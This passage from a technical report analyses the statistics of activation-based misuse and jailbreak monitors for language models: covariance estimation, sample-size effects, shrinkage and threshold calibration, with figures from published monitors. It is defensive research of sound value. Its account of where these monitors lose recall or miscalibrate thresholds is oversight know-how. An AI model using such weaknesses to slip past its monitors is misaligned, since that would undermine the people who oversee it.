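where tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The formula follows from rotating u onto A's principal directions, where uᵀAu becomes Σᵢ aᵢuᵢ² with aᵢ the eigenvalues of A. Squaring that gives terms in uᵢ⁴, which average 3/(d(d + 2)), and terms in uᵢ²uⱼ², which average 1/(d(d + 2)). Müller and Hein then averaged the score over all classes. Because it is a squared quantity, its square root is easier to read:

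| Image classifier | Score, raw features | Typical deviation in variance | Score, unit length | Typical deviation in variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SwinV2-B | 0.26 | 51% | 0.12 | 35% |
| DeiT3-B | 0.24 | 49% | 0.15 | 39% |
| ViT-B with steady lengths | 0.05 | 22% | 0.05 | 22% |

The ViT, which had the best-behaved lengths, also came closest to a shared covariance, and length normalisation helped the other two.

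However, the score can miss differences in the shape of the covariance. A random direction in a thousand dimensions mixes all the principal directions, so increases in some cancel decreases in others. If a class has 50% more variance than the shared covariance in every direction, the score is 0.25. If it has 50% more in half the directions and 50% less in the other half, the score at SwinV2-B's d = 1024 is only about 0.0005. A high score therefore means that classes differ in overall variance, but classes with a low score may still differ in shape, which determines the LDA weights.

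Müller and Hein also set the detector to accept 95% of familiar images and checked which classes the wrongly rejected images came from. The rejected images came from 634 of the 1,000 classes with SwinV2-B's raw features, and from 728 with features normalised to unit length. ImageNet's usual test set has 50 images per class, so if the classes had equal covariances, the rejected images would come from about 920 classes by chance. The false alarms were still concentrated in some classes after normalisation.

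A monitor's builder can get most of the information in this score from a modest number of harmful examples. The builder averages the squared distance of held-out harmful prompts from the harmful mean, does the same for held-out benign prompts and the benign mean, and divides one average by the other, using the same covariance throughout. A ratio of 1 means equal overall spread, but the classes' variances can still differ in individual directions. The builder should therefore also compare their variances along the LDA direction, where a difference matters most for LDA.

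### The nearest measurements on language models

Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee (2026) come closest to testing for a shared covariance on harmful text in *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?*. They took 100 hateful and 100 other tweets from a single collection about the 2020 US election, averaged each tweet's final-layer activations over its tokens, and kept the 50 highest-variance directions. They then divided the size of the difference between the two groups' covariance matrices by the matrices' average size, measuring size as the square root of the sum of squared entries. This ratio is 0 when the covariances are equal. They also shuffled the labels 1,000 times to see what ratios chance would produce.

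| Pair of text classes | GPT-OSS-20B | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|
| Computer science and Shakespeare | 1.24 (p < 0.001) | 1.27 (p < 0.001) |
| Information security and theory of computation | 1.27 (p < 0.001) | 1.20 (p < 0.001) |
| Hateful and other tweets | 0.42 (p = 0.025) | 0.49 (p = 0.130) |

A difference of 0.42 can arise from sampling error alone when samples are small. Two samples of 100 from the same Gaussian would differ by about 0.4 if its participation ratio were 8. This fits the weak p-values for the tweets. The evidence for a difference is modest in GPT-OSS-20B and close to absent in BERT. The measure depends mostly on high-variance directions, while squared distance weights all directions equally, so a larger difference could exist in the thousands of directions that the projection dropped.

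The differences between harmless subjects are more striking. Shuffling may account for some of this. When two classes have different means, each shuffled group mixes both, which makes the groups' covariances look alike and any real difference look more significant. Subtracting the class means before shuffling would remove this problem. Still, the values are large enough to suggest that a single covariance may fit poorly within benign traffic, even if it fits hateful and ordinary tweets equally well.

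Lee, Seo and Lim provide indirect evidence from factual and hallucinated answers. When they removed the difference between the class means, detection fell to chance, with an AUROC of 0.50. They used a logistic classifier, which is linear and so can't exploit a difference in covariance between classes with equal means. The two classes could therefore still have different covariances.

When the difference in means was kept, LDA with a regularised shared covariance reached an AUROC of 0.920, compared with 0.952 for a regularised logistic probe. One suggested reason for the gap is non-Gaussian structure, and unequal covariances could be another.

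### Minority groups in benign traffic

Benign traffic mixes chat, source code, pasted tables and dozens of languages. Suppose all benign scores have mean 0, with standard deviation 1 for 90% of inputs and 3 for the other 10%. The pooled variance is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 9 = 1.8, so the nominal 1% threshold is 2.33 × √1.8, or 3.12.

| | Majority flagged | Minority flagged | All benign inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
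| Threshold from the pooled variance (3.12) | 0.1% | 15% | 1.6% |
| Threshold from observed scores (3.85) | under 0.01% | 10% | 1% |

The overall false-alarm rate is only 1.6%, but about 95% of the false alarms fall on a tenth of the users. Setting the threshold from observed scores corrects the overall rate but not the imbalance, and it lowers recall in the majority group. If harmful requests from that group have a mean score of 3, the monitor would catch 75% of them at the group's own 1% threshold, but only 20% at the shared threshold of 3.85.

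A one-class monitor is far more sensitive to this because its score sums over so many directions. If the minority has 10% more variance than the majority in each of 4,096 directions, a monitor using the exact pooled covariance and a chi-square threshold of 4,310 flags about 0.3% of the majority and 94% of the minority.

LDA is affected only by differences along its one direction, and Chrabąszcz and colleagues report mostly low false-positive rates. On Llama 3.1 8B, their detector passed all 164 coding prompts and all 1,319 school maths problems, and flagged 4% of ordinary instructions. But on a version of Llama 8B trained on the outputs of a DeepSeek reasoning model, it flagged 51% of the 2,744 questions from the knowledge test MMLU, while still passing all the code and maths. A shifted mean could cause this as easily as a wider spread. An average over all benign prompts would have hidden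 most of the problem, so a builder needs a separate false-positive rate for each sizeable group of prompts.

### What published monitors do

Three recent designs handle the covariance differently:

| Monitor | Covariance | Coordinates | Training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaptiveGuard | Shared | 768 | 6,905 safe, 12,233 unsafe |
| TrajGuard | Separate | 64 per layer, after projection | 8,000 benign, 10,000 malicious |
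| Multi-Layer Latent Prototypes | Shared | 4096 per layer in Llama 3.1 8B | 100 up to a full public training set |

*AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) aims to detect jailbreaks that resemble neither ordinary safe prompts nor plainly worded unsafe ones. It fine-tunes GPT-2, a small language model, to classify prompts, gives each class its own mean, and flags any prompt far from both means. The threshold is the 99th percentile of the training scores. In a test on 1,050 jailbreaks of ten types and 954 ordinary prompts, it caught 95.5% of the jailbreaks, and 96.8% of the prompts it flagged were jailbreaks.

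Those figures imply about 33 false alarms, or 3.5% of the ordinary prompts, although the threshold was meant to give 1%. Unequal covariances could contribute to the excess, but so could setting the threshold on the same examples used to estimate the covariance. Training also contributed to the high recall. Yang and colleagues used 17,176 other jailbreak prompts to train the model to separate jailbreaks from ordinary text, so the result may not hold for activations from an unmodified chat model.

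**TrajGuard**, a monitor by Liu and colleagues that follows a response as the model writes it, projects each layer onto 64 directions. This makes separate covariances practical because each matrix has only 2,080 distinct entries. It also adds a small constant to every variance for stability. TrajGuard raises an alarm only after three consecutive scores exceed the 99.5th percentile of benign scores, and a language model then judges whether the text is harmful. Across 12 kinds of attack, this process cut the average success rate from 75% to 5% on Vicuna-7B and from 57% to 4% on Llama-3.1-8B.

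Much of the precision comes from the judge. False positives on Vicuna-7B rose by 18.4 percentage points without the judge and by 1.0 with it. Many of the benign test prompts sounded dangerous, which probably explains much of the gap from the intended 0.5%. Separate covariances evidently don't guarantee an accurate threshold when the test prompts differ from the reference set.

**Multi-Layer Latent Prototypes** fits an LDA-style classifier to the last prompt token at each layer, then learns which layers to combine. Chrabąszcz and colleagues report its F1 score, which combines recall and precision (the share of flagged inputs that are harmful) and has a maximum of 100. Averaged over eight collections of prompts, F1 was between 86 and 90 on four models with seven or eight billion parameters. WildGuard, the best of the dedicated safety classifiers they compared, scored 89. On Llama, F1 was 83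 with 100 training examples and 86 with 1,000.

Their comparisons are the most informative about the covariance. Using only the last layer, replacing ordinary distance with Mahalanobis distance raised F1 from 77 to 86 on Llama and from 75 to 85 on Qwen3-8B. This shows that modelling the covariance helps, but not that safe and harmful prompts share one. They also tried other classifiers on single layers, including a small neural network, a random forest and boosted decision trees. These can all exploit differences in spread that a linear rule can't, but none of them beat the shared-covariance classifier on any of the four models. If safe and harmful prompts differed greatly in covariance, at least one of these classifiers would probably have benefited. This isn't conclusive, because flexible classifiers also overfit more easily in 4,096 dimensions.

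None of the three papers reports a test of equal covariances or compares shared and separate covariances on the same activations. The comparison would be easy in TrajGuard's setting, where thousands of examples per class are plenty to estimate the 2,080 distinct entries in each covariance matrix. It would only require fitting a second model with the two matrices pooled, then comparing the models' recall at the same false-positive rate on prompts held out from both fits.

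## How many examples does the covariance estimate need?

At d = 4096, a monitor needs tens of thousands of independent examples to rank inputs well. It needs millions for a threshold from the chi-square formula to give close to the intended false-positive rate. Both figures assume Gaussian activations, so heavy tails and unequal covariances cause further errors. *Linear Discriminant Analysis with Gradient Optimization* (Shen and Dong, 2025) describes covariance estimation as the main bottleneck of LDA.

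### Fewer examples than coordinates

The usual estimate of the covariance is

Σ̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̄)(xᵢ − x̄)ᵀ

where x̄ is the average of the n benign activations. Each term in the sum describes variation along one direction, the one from the average to example i. The n deviations add up to zero, so they span at most n − 1 directions. If n is no larger than d, at least one direction is perpendicular to all of them. The estimated variance there is zero, and D² would have to divide by it.

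Two benign examples are too few to estimate a covariance in two coordinates. If the examples are (12, 5) and (8, 3), all their variation lies along the line that joins them, so the estimated variance perpendicular to that line is zero. A new input at (10, 5) is only one unit from their mean, (10, 4), but it is off the line, so its squared Mahalanobis distance is infinite.

The covariance estimate becomes invertible at n = 4,097 but is still useless. At that sample size, every example used in the fit has a squared distance of exactly 4,096, however typical or strange it is, and the average squared distance of new benign inputs is infinite.

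### How sampling noise spreads the eigenvalues

With 20,000 examples, each entry of the covariance estimate is quite accurate. If the true covariance is the identity matrix, its off-diagonal entries are zero, and their estimates have a standard error of only 0.007. But there are 8.4 million distinct entries, and their errors combine to distort the eigenvalues by far more than 0.007.

The Marchenko-Pastur law, which Vladimir Marchenko and Leonid Pastur published in 1967, gives the size of the distortion. Let d and n both grow while the ratio c = d/n stays fixed below 1. If every true eigenvalue is 1, the estimated eigenvalues fill the interval

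(1 − √c)² to (1 + √c)²

and their density at a value λ inside it is

√((λ₊ − λ)(λ − λ₋)) / (2πcλ)

where λ₋ and λ₊ are the ends of the interval. The largest eigenvalues come out too large and the smallest too small. At n = 20,000 and d = 4096, the estimated variances run from 0.30 to 2.1, although the true variance is 1 in every direction.

We can treat the true covariance as the identity, even though real activations have very unequal variances. Whitening the data with the true covariance leaves every D² value unchanged, including those computed from an estimated covariance.

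Underestimating a direction's variance inflates the average squared distance of new benign inputs. At n = 5,000, the lower end of the interval is 0.009, and a direction with that estimated variance adds about 111 to the average instead of 1. Directions with overestimated variance can't offset this, because none of them can add less than zero.

### Distances on new inputs

For Gaussian data, the average of the inverse has a simple form. Wang and Jiang (2017), in *On the dimension effect of regularized linear discriminant analysis*, give it for a covariance pooled over two classes. The version for a single class is

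average of Σ̂⁻¹ = n/(n − d − 2) × Σ⁻¹

A new activation also differs from the estimated mean by slightly more than from the true mean, which multiplies its average squared distance by 1 + 1/n. The average squared distance of a new benign input is therefore d(n + 1)/(n − d − 2). On the examples used in the fit, the average is d, whatever the data look like. Dividing one by the other gives the inflation on new inputs:

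(n + 1)/(n − d − 2)

Examples used to fit the covariance have smaller distances than new inputs because each one stretches the estimated covariance towards itself. At n = 5,000, no example in the fit can have a squared distance above 4,999, but new benign inputs average about 22,700.

The table shows what this does at d = 4096 to a one-class monitor that uses the chi-square threshold of about 4310, which should flag 1% of benign inputs:

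| Examples (n) | Range of estimated variances (true value 1) | Inflation on new inputs | Benign inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.009 to 3.6 | 5.5 | nearly all |
| 20,000 | 0.30 to 2.1 | 1.26 | nearly all |
| 50,000 | 0.51 to 1.7 | 1.09 | 93% |
| 200,000 | 0.73 to 1.3 | 1.02 | 9% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.88 to 1.1 | 1.004 | 1.6% |

The threshold is only 5% above the predicted mean, so inflation by a factor of 1.05, which occurs at about 83,000 examples, puts the average benign input at the threshold. Even with a pool as large as Chen, Kur and colleagues' 206,000 safe examples, the formula's threshold would flag about 8% of benign inputs.

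The number of examples needed grows faster than the number of coordinates. When n is well above d, inflation adds about d × d/n = d²/n to the average squared distance. The threshold stays roughly right only if this is small compared with the benign standard deviation, √(2d). That requires

d²/n ≪ √(2d), or n ≫ d^1.5/√2

At d = 4096, d^1.5 is 262,144. With that many examples, the monitor flags 5.6% of benign inputs, and with ten times as many, it flags 1.2%.

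#### Correcting the formula

A builder who has fewer examples can use a different formula. Comparing one new observation with a reference sample is a case of Hotelling's T² test, which statisticians have used since the 1930s. If the data are Gaussian and the examples are independent, then

D² × (n − d) / (d(n + 1))

follows an F distribution with d and n − d degrees of freedom. This takes the estimation error into account exactly, and it works for any n above d. At n = 20,000 it moves the 1% threshold from 4310 to about 5450.

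But the corrected threshold is sensitive to the effective number of independent examples. If the 20,000 examples are only as informative as 19,000 independent ones, the monitor flags about 4% of benign inputs instead of 1%. Setting the threshold from the scores of held-out benign examples avoids both formulas.

Correcting the threshold also doesn't make the test more powerful. Robinson and Latimer (2025), in *Spectrally Robust Covariance Shrinkage for Hotelling's T^2 in High Dimensions*, study the test with a single new observation and mention detecting unfamiliar inputs to neural classifiers as one use. They point out that the ordinary sample covariance minimises the loss of detection performance when n is far above d, but there is no reason to expect this when n and d are comparable.

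### Ranking needs fewer examples

A uniform inflation leaves AUROC unchanged. The ranking suffers only because the estimated covariance gives some directions too much weight and others too little.

For a one-class monitor, suppose harmful activations are benign ones shifted by r standard deviations. Estimation error multiplies the average increase in D² by 1/(1 − d/n), and the standard deviation of benign scores by 1/(1 − d/n)^1.5. The noise grows more than the signal, and the AUROC becomes approximately

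Φ( √(1 − d/n) × r² / √(4d + 4r²) )

This is the earlier formula for a known covariance with one extra factor, √(1 − d/n). For a shift of 17 standard deviations at d = 4096, the AUROC is 0.985 with the true covariance, 0.97 with 20,000 examples and 0.82 with 5,000. At n = 20,000, the monitor ranks inputs almost as well as it would with the true covariance, even though the chi-square threshold flags nearly every benign input.

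#### The error of LDA

A. D. Deev and Šarūnas Raudys published similar, simple formulas for LDA's expected error in the Soviet Union in the early 1970s, according to *Generalization Error of Randomized Linear Zero Empirical Error Classifier* (Dičiūnas and Raudys, 2000). *Results in statistical discriminant analysis* (Raudys and Young, 2004) says that most Soviet work in this field remained unknown to Western statisticians.

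Let Δ be the distance between the class means in standard deviations, after whitening. Suppose that n counts both classes together, that each class has n/2 examples, and that both kinds of error matter equally. The error rate is then

Φ( −Δ² √(1 − d/n) / (2√(Δ² + 4d/n)) )

Wang and Jiang prove this for two Gaussian classes with a shared covariance. Dobriban and Wager (2015), in *High-Dimensional Asymptotics of Prediction*, derive the same formula from a broader theory that also covers regularised LDA. With unlimited data, the formula reduces to Φ(−Δ/2), the lowest error any classifier can achieve.

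The factor √(1 − d/n) comes from estimating the covariance, and the same factor appears for the one-class monitor. The term 4d/n comes from estimating the two means. Each mean is an average of n/2 examples, so its squared error in whitened units is d/(n/2), or 2d/n, and the two errors add up to 4d/n.

For classes 3 standard deviations apart and d = 4096, the formula gives:

| Examples (n) | Error | AUROC | Recall at 1% false positives |
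|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 29% | 0.78 | 11% |
| 20,000 | 10% | 0.96 | 59% |
| 100,000 | 7.3% | 0.98 | 72% |
| Unlimited | 6.7% | 0.98 | 75% |

Errors in the estimated covariance cause most of the loss of accuracy when n is close to d. At n = 5,000, these errors alone would raise the error rate from 6.7% to 26%, while errors in the means alone would raise it to 10%.

With 100,000 examples, LDA performs nearly as well as it can, but a one-class monitor using the chi-square threshold would still flag roughly a third of benign inputs. AUROC is a poor guide to whether a builder has enough data. In the table, it rises by less than 0.02 between 20,000 and 100,000 examples, while recall rises by 13 percentage points.

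#### When harmful examples are scarce

Misuse monitors are rarely trained on equal numbers of harmful and benign examples. When the numbers differ, the term 4d/n becomes d/n₀ + d/n₁, where n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of benign and harmful examples. With 20,000 benign and 200 harmful examples, this comes to 20.7, nearly all of it from error in estimating the harmful mean. If the classes are again 3 standard deviations apart, recall at a 1% false-positive rate is about 20%. Unlimited benign examples would make the covariance exact but raise recall only to 25%. A few hundred more harmful examples would improve recall more than a million more benign ones.

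Unequal class sizes also bias LDA's default threshold, which is halfway between the two estimated means. Estimation error in the harmful mean makes every input seem further from the harmful class than it is. In this example, the default threshold misses 82% of harmful inputs and flags 0.8% of benign ones. Wang and Jiang derive a correction that balances the two error rates, making both 23% here. Choosing the threshold from observed benign scores makes this correction unnecessary.

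### Correlated examples count for less

These formulas all assume independent examples. Recording an activation at every token can yield millions of examples from a modest number of conversations, but tokens from one conversation share a topic, a language and a style, so much of the information in their activations is repeated.

Suppose each conversation supplies m activations, and any two from the same conversation have correlation ρ in every direction. An entry of the covariance is an average of products of deviations. For Gaussian data, the products from two such activations have correlation ρ². The n activations together then determine the covariance about as precisely as

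n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ²)

independent ones. This is the effective sample size. With 300 tokens per conversation and a correlation of 0.5, each conversation counts as about 4 independent examples. With a correlation of 0.1 it counts as about 75. The means suffer more, because their formula has ρ in place of ρ². At a correlation of 0.5, a conversation counts as only 2 examples for estimating a mean.

A sample of 20,000 conversations of 300 tokens each contains 6 million activations, but if activations within a conversation have a correlation of 0.5, the effective sample size is about 79,000. Distances on tokens from new conversations are then inflated by about 5%, and the chi-square threshold flags about half of benign tokens, compared with about 1% if the 6 million activations were independent.

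The formula stops working when the effective sample size is close to d or below it, where the estimated covariance can be badly wrong but still invertible. For example, 1,000 such conversations provide 300,000 activations. In each direction, half the variance comes from differences between conversations and half from differences between tokens within a conversation. The 300,000 tokens are enough to estimate the within-conversation half well. But 1,000 conversations can differ from their average in at most 999 directions, so in the other 3,097 the estimate includes only the within-conversation variance, which is half the true total. New conversations also differ in those 3,097 directions, which therefore contribute twice as much to D² as they should. The average squared distance on new inputs is about 1.6 times what it should be, whereas the formula for independent examples predicts 1.01.

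Using a single correlation for all directions is a simplification. Directions that respond to the current word change from token to token, so one conversation supplies many nearly independent values for them. Directions that respond to the topic may hardly change during a conversation, so for them it counts as little more than one example. The shortage of independent examples is therefore worst in the topic directions, where many misuse signals probably lie.

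Monitors that read one activation per prompt avoid this problem within conversations, but their reference sets can still contain near-duplicates, such as prompts built from one template or sent by one user. The builder should split off held-out data by conversation, template or user. If tokens from one conversation fall on both sides of the split, the held-out distances will be smaller than those of new inputs.

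Correlation also complicates the use of the Marchenko-Pastur law as a test for structure. *Structure and Redundancy in Large Language Models* (Ettori, 2026) treats eigenvalues inside the law's interval as noise and those above it as signal. One of its tools, EigenTrack, applies this to a sliding window of recent tokens and feeds summaries of the eigenvalues to a small recurrent network that detects hallucinations. It reached an AUROC of 0.894 on a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. Correlated tokens push eigenvalues outside the interval even when no direction has unusual variance, so an outlying eigenvalue can mean only that neighbouring tokens resemble each other. Such eigenvalues may still help EigenTrack, which learns from labelled examples which patterns indicate hallucinations, but they make the interval a weak test of which directions reflect real structure.

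### Measurements on language models

Sample sizes in published work are often close to the number of coordinates. In a study of hallucinated answers, Lee, Seo and Lim used four-fifths of each dataset for each fit. For the smallest dataset, that was about 3,300 examples, fewer than the number of coordinates in any of their three models, so the ordinary covariance had no inverse.

When they whitened the activations before training their logistic probe, average AUROC fell from 0.952 to 0.790. They attribute this to noise in low-variance directions, as the Marchenko-Pastur law would suggest. But on raw activations, the probe's penalty on large weights limits its use of low-variance directions, which need large weights to have any effect. Whitening removes this limit, so part of the drop would probably remain even with a perfect covariance estimate.

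They also conclude that poor covariance estimates explain about 73% of the gap between the logistic probe and a projection onto the plain difference between class means, because LDA with shrinkage (which stabilises the covariance estimate) closes that much of it. But the plain difference doesn't use a covariance, so the comparison shows only that using one helps. It doesn't measure how much accuracy LDA loses by estimating the covariance from too few examples.

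Bhandari and colleagues tested this more directly by fitting LDA to different amounts of data. They appended the word "True" or "False" to a model's own answer to a trivia question, and trained probes to detect whether the word was right about the answer. They read the activation at that word. For two models, they fitted LDA first to 20,000 examples and then to the full 1.22 million, and compared it with a small neural network trained on the full set. These are the AUROCs on new questions from the same dataset:

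| Model | Coordinates | LDA, 20,000 examples | LDA, 1.22 million | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3,072 | 0.557 | 0.610 | 0.687 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 2,048 | 0.599 | 0.632 | 0.732 |

The extra data raised LDA's AUROC by 0.054 on Llama, closing 41% of the gap to the neural network, and by 0.033 on Qwen, closing 25%. LDA also improved on two question sets it had not been trained on, by 0.052 and 0.081 on Llama but only 0.022 and 0.006 on Qwen.

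The classical formula predicts the effect of sample size well here. We can take the AUROCs that full-data LDA reached on validation questions, 0.656 for Llama and 0.696 for Qwen, as the best LDA could do, and convert them to Δ. The formula then predicts AUROCs of 0.586 and 0.642 with 20,000 examples, and the measured values were 0.593 and 0.649. The match is encouraging because these activations may not be Gaussian, but it covers only two models. On Llama, the full-data and 20,000-example fits also used different layers, each chosen for its validation score.

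With the full data, shrinkage made little difference. The Ledoit-Wolf method, which calculates the amount of shrinkage from the data, applied almost none. But the method assumes independent examples, which makes this weaker evidence that the data were sufficient. The 1.22 million examples came from only 20,000 questions, or about 61 per question, because each question had up to 32 answers and each answer was used once with each of the two appended words. In the worst case, where further examples from the same question add no information, the effective sample size on Llama is only 6.5 times the number of coordinates, instead of 400 times by raw count. The gain over 20,000 examples shows that the repeated questions did add information, though not how much.

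Choosing the shrinkage by its performance on separate questions doesn't require the examples to be independent. Bhandari and colleagues tried this too, and test AUROC changed by at most 0.010 on Llama and by less than 0.001 on Qwen. Discarding all correlations between coordinates lowered validation AUROC from 0.61–0.77 to 0.52–0.65, depending on the model. The correlations are therefore worth estimating, and noise in the estimate probably doesn't explain why LDA did worse than the neural network.

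The remaining gap of 0.08 to 0.10 suggests that the signal isn't confined to one linear direction, but much of the gap may come from how the task was built. The correct label depends on the combination of whether the answer is right and which word follows it. If the model represents these two facts separately, a neural network can combine them but a linear probe can't. Bhandari and colleagues acknowledge that their network may be doing this. In Lee, Seo and Lim's simpler task, where the probe only had to separate factual from hallucinated answers, a neural network and a regularised logistic probe differed by at most 0.002 in AUROC.

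## How much does covariance shrinkage repair?

Shrinkage can repair much of the damage to ranking when a monitor has few examples per coordinate, and it makes squared distance and LDA possible when there are fewer examples than coordinates. But the most common version, Ledoit-Wolf, minimises error in the entries of the covariance matrix. When variance differs greatly between directions, it leaves the smallest eigenvalues, which squared distance depends on heavily, almost as wrong as before. No version helps if the activations aren't Gaussian or the traffic has changed.

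### How linear shrinkage works

Sampling noise makes the largest estimated eigenvalues too large and the smallest too small, as the Marchenko-Pastur law describes. Linear shrinkage pulls them all back towards their average by mixing the estimated covariance Σ̂ with a simple target:

Σ̂_ρ = (1 − ρ)Σ̂ + ρτI

Here I is the identity matrix, τ is the average estimated variance per coordinate, and the strength ρ lies between 0 and 1. Shrinkage keeps the principal directions the same and changes each eigenvalue λ to (1 − ρ)λ + ρτ. A zero eigenvalue becomes ρτ, so the matrix has an inverse. In the earlier case with only two examples, (12, 5) and (8, 3), shrinkage with ρ = 0.2 reduces the squared distance of the input at (10, 5) from infinity to 1.6.

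Olivier Ledoit and Michael Wolf published a formula for ρ in 2004. Write ‖A‖² for the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Mixing in the target reduces sampling noise but adds bias, because the true covariance Σ isn't τI. The expected squared error is

(1 − ρ)²N + ρ²B

where N is the expected value of ‖Σ̂ − Σ‖² and B is ‖Σ − τI‖². This is smallest at ρ = N/(N + B). The builder can estimate N from how much individual examples disagree with the average:

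N ≈ (1/n²) Σᵢ ‖yᵢyᵢᵀ − Σ̂‖²

where yᵢ is the deviation of example i from the mean. The observed ‖Σ̂ − τI‖² contains both noise and real structure, so it estimates N + B.

For the four benign points in the earlier example, Σ̂ has 2.5 on the diagonal and 2 off it. Each yᵢyᵢᵀ differs from Σ̂ by 1.5 in both diagonal entries, a total squared difference of 4.5, so N ≈ 4 × 4.5/16 = 1.125. The off-diagonal entries give ‖Σ̂ − τI‖² = 8, so ρ is 1.125/8, or about 0.14. Shrinkage moves the eigenvalues from 4.5 and 0.5 to 4.2 and 0.78. P's squared distance rises from 4 to 4.3, while Q's falls from 36 to 23, so Q's unusual combination still stands out, but less.

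### Accurate entries, inaccurate distances

For Gaussian data, N has a simple form, and the Ledoit-Wolf strength becomes

ρ = ((r + 1)/n) / ((r + 1)/n + 1 − r/d)

where r is the participation ratio. The strength therefore depends mainly on how n compares with r, and hardly at all on how it compares with d. In the 1/j spectrum used earlier, r is 48 and d is 4096. Ledoit-Wolf then shrinks about as little as it would if the activations had only a few dozen coordinates, because the loudest directions account for nearly all the error in the entries. Squared distance gives all 4096 directions equal weight.

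The effect shows up clearly at n = 5,000. The table assumes Gaussian activations with the 1/j spectrum and harmful inputs shifted by 17 standard deviations, with every direction equally likely after whitening:

| Shrinkage strength | Average benign D², relative to 4096 | AUROC | Recall at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5 | 0.82 | 15% |
| 0.0098 (Ledoit-Wolf) | 3.1 | 0.91 | 33% |
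| 0.19 (best for detection) | 0.86 | 0.96 | 60% |
| Covariance known exactly | 1 | 0.985 | 78% |

Ledoit-Wolf shrinkage recovers about half of the lost AUROC, but the shrinkage strength that gives the best detection is almost 20 times higher than the one it chooses. At that higher strength, benign distances average less than d, so the chi-square threshold would flag almost nothing. A builder who shrinks the covariance therefore can't keep using the chi-square formula to set the threshold.

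At n = 20,000, the Ledoit-Wolf shrinkage strength is only 0.0025. Shrinking by this amount lowers the average benign distance from 1.26d to 1.24d and leaves AUROC at 0.97. Ranking needs little repair at this sample size, but the chi-square threshold is still badly wrong. A shrinkage strength near zero, like the one Bhandari and colleagues obtained, therefore doesn't show that the small eigenvalues are accurate.

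Some published monitors reduce the number of dimensions before applying shrinkage. Min and colleagues apply Ledoit-Wolf shrinkage to 28 to 48 layer scores with only 200 clean examples, so it can reduce noise in the covariance estimate. Liu and colleagues shrink covariances in 64 dimensions with at least 8,000 examples per class. With that much data, shrinkage mainly protects against numerical problems.

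### Ridge terms and diagonal covariances

A ridge term adds a constant λ to every variance. Sadeghi and Becker point out that this is equivalent to linear shrinkage with ρ = λ/(λ + τ), where τ is the average variance, apart from an overall scale that does not affect ranking. The effect of a given λ therefore depends on τ, which was about 0.01 in their LLaMA model and between 4,000 and 7,000 in Gemma. A ridge of 1 would almost erase the covariance structure in LLaMA and have almost no effect in Gemma.

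The best ridge varied, even as a multiple of τ. For truthfulness it was between 0.3τ and 3τ in all three models. For sentiment in LLaMA it was 3τ when the input was up to 120 words of a review, and 32τ when the input was only the first 24 words with a fixed phrase added. A builder with labelled examples can choose the ridge on held-out data, but the builder of a one-class monitor has no harmful examples to use for this.

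A more drastic simplification is to keep the variance of each coordinate and set every covariance between coordinates to zero. At d = 4096, this leaves 4096 variances to estimate instead of 8.4 million entries. But the monitor can then no longer detect unusual combinations of coordinate values. In the two-coordinate example, P and Q would both get a squared distance of 7.2.

Talur, Smirnov and Missault (2023), in *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance*, compared these estimates on a task where a dialogue system has to recognise requests it doesn't support. They used 768-dimensional features from RoBERTa, fine-tuned on a few examples of each supported kind of request. Where the sample covariance had no inverse, they used a pseudo-inverse, which ignores directions with zero estimated variance. These are the AUROCs:

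| Dataset | Examples | Sample covariance | Diagonal | Ledoit-Wolf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROSTD, 3 kinds of request | 15 | 0.714 | 0.948 | 0.949 |
| SNIPS, 5 kinds | 25 | 0.766 | 0.905 | 0.902 |
| ROSTD, 12 kinds | 60 | 0.851 | 0.939 | 0.943 |
| CLINC150, 150 kinds | 750 | 0.943 | 0.944 | 0.948 |
| CLINC150, 150 kinds | 1,500 | 0.961 | 0.957 | 0.960 |

The gains from shrinkage are very large with tens of examples and vanish at 1,500, about two per coordinate. A fixed shrinkage strength of 0.1 worked as well as the Ledoit-Wolf formula. In the 12-kind test, Talur and colleagues also estimated the covariance from about 30,000 examples without changing the network, and AUROC reached 0.989. Shrinkage with 60 examples closed about two-thirds of the gap between the sample covariance and that result. But at a threshold that caught 95% of unsupported requests, shrinkage still flagged 19% of supported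 ones, compared with 36% for the sample covariance.

The diagonal estimate probably did well because fine-tuning had packed each kind of request into a tight cluster. In general-purpose models, Bhandari and colleagues lost a lot of accuracy when they discarded correlations. In *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models*, Rossi, Aerni and colleagues (2025) tested covariance estimates on a language model's losses on 128 tokens instead of its activations. They treated the covariance from 484 trained copies of the model as the truth. The diagonal estimate stayed far from it however many copies they used, while a shrinkage estimate was closer with few copies and matched it as they added more.

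### Low-rank models and the spiked-covariance threshold

A low-rank-plus-noise model assumes that a few directions have large variances and all the others share one noise variance. Statisticians study the simplest case as the spiked covariance model. If the noise variance is 1 and c = d/n, a direction with true variance ℓ stands out from the noise only if

ℓ > 1 + √c

Below this threshold, its estimated eigenvalue cannot be distinguished from those produced by noise, and no estimated principal direction points reliably towards it. *Optimal Eigenvalue Shrinkage in the Semicircle Limit* (2022) notes that the variances above the threshold can be estimated consistently, meaning the error goes to zero as the dimension and the sample size grow together.

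At d = 4096, the threshold is 1.91 with 5,000 examples, 1.45 with 20,000 and 1.14 with 200,000. A direction with 40% more variance than the noise is therefore undetectable with 20,000 examples.

Directions above the threshold are still distorted. The estimated eigenvalue approaches ℓ(1 + c/(ℓ − 1)), and the squared cosine of the angle between the estimated and true directions approaches

(1 − c/(ℓ − 1)²) / (1 + c/(ℓ − 1))

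With 20,000 examples and a true variance of 2, the estimated variance is 2.4 and the estimated direction is off by about 36 degrees. The builder can correct the estimated variance (the eigenvalue) with a formula, but this doesn't fix the direction.

The low-variance directions of real activations also don't all have the same variance. With the 1/j spectrum again, suppose the builder knows the 100 highest-variance directions exactly and gives the other 3,996 their average variance. This overstates the smallest variance almost fourfold and understates the 101st about elevenfold. Squared distances for benign inputs still average 4096, but their standard deviation is 151 instead of 90, and the chi-square threshold flags about 8% of benign inputs instead of 1%.

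### Shrinking each eigenvalue separately

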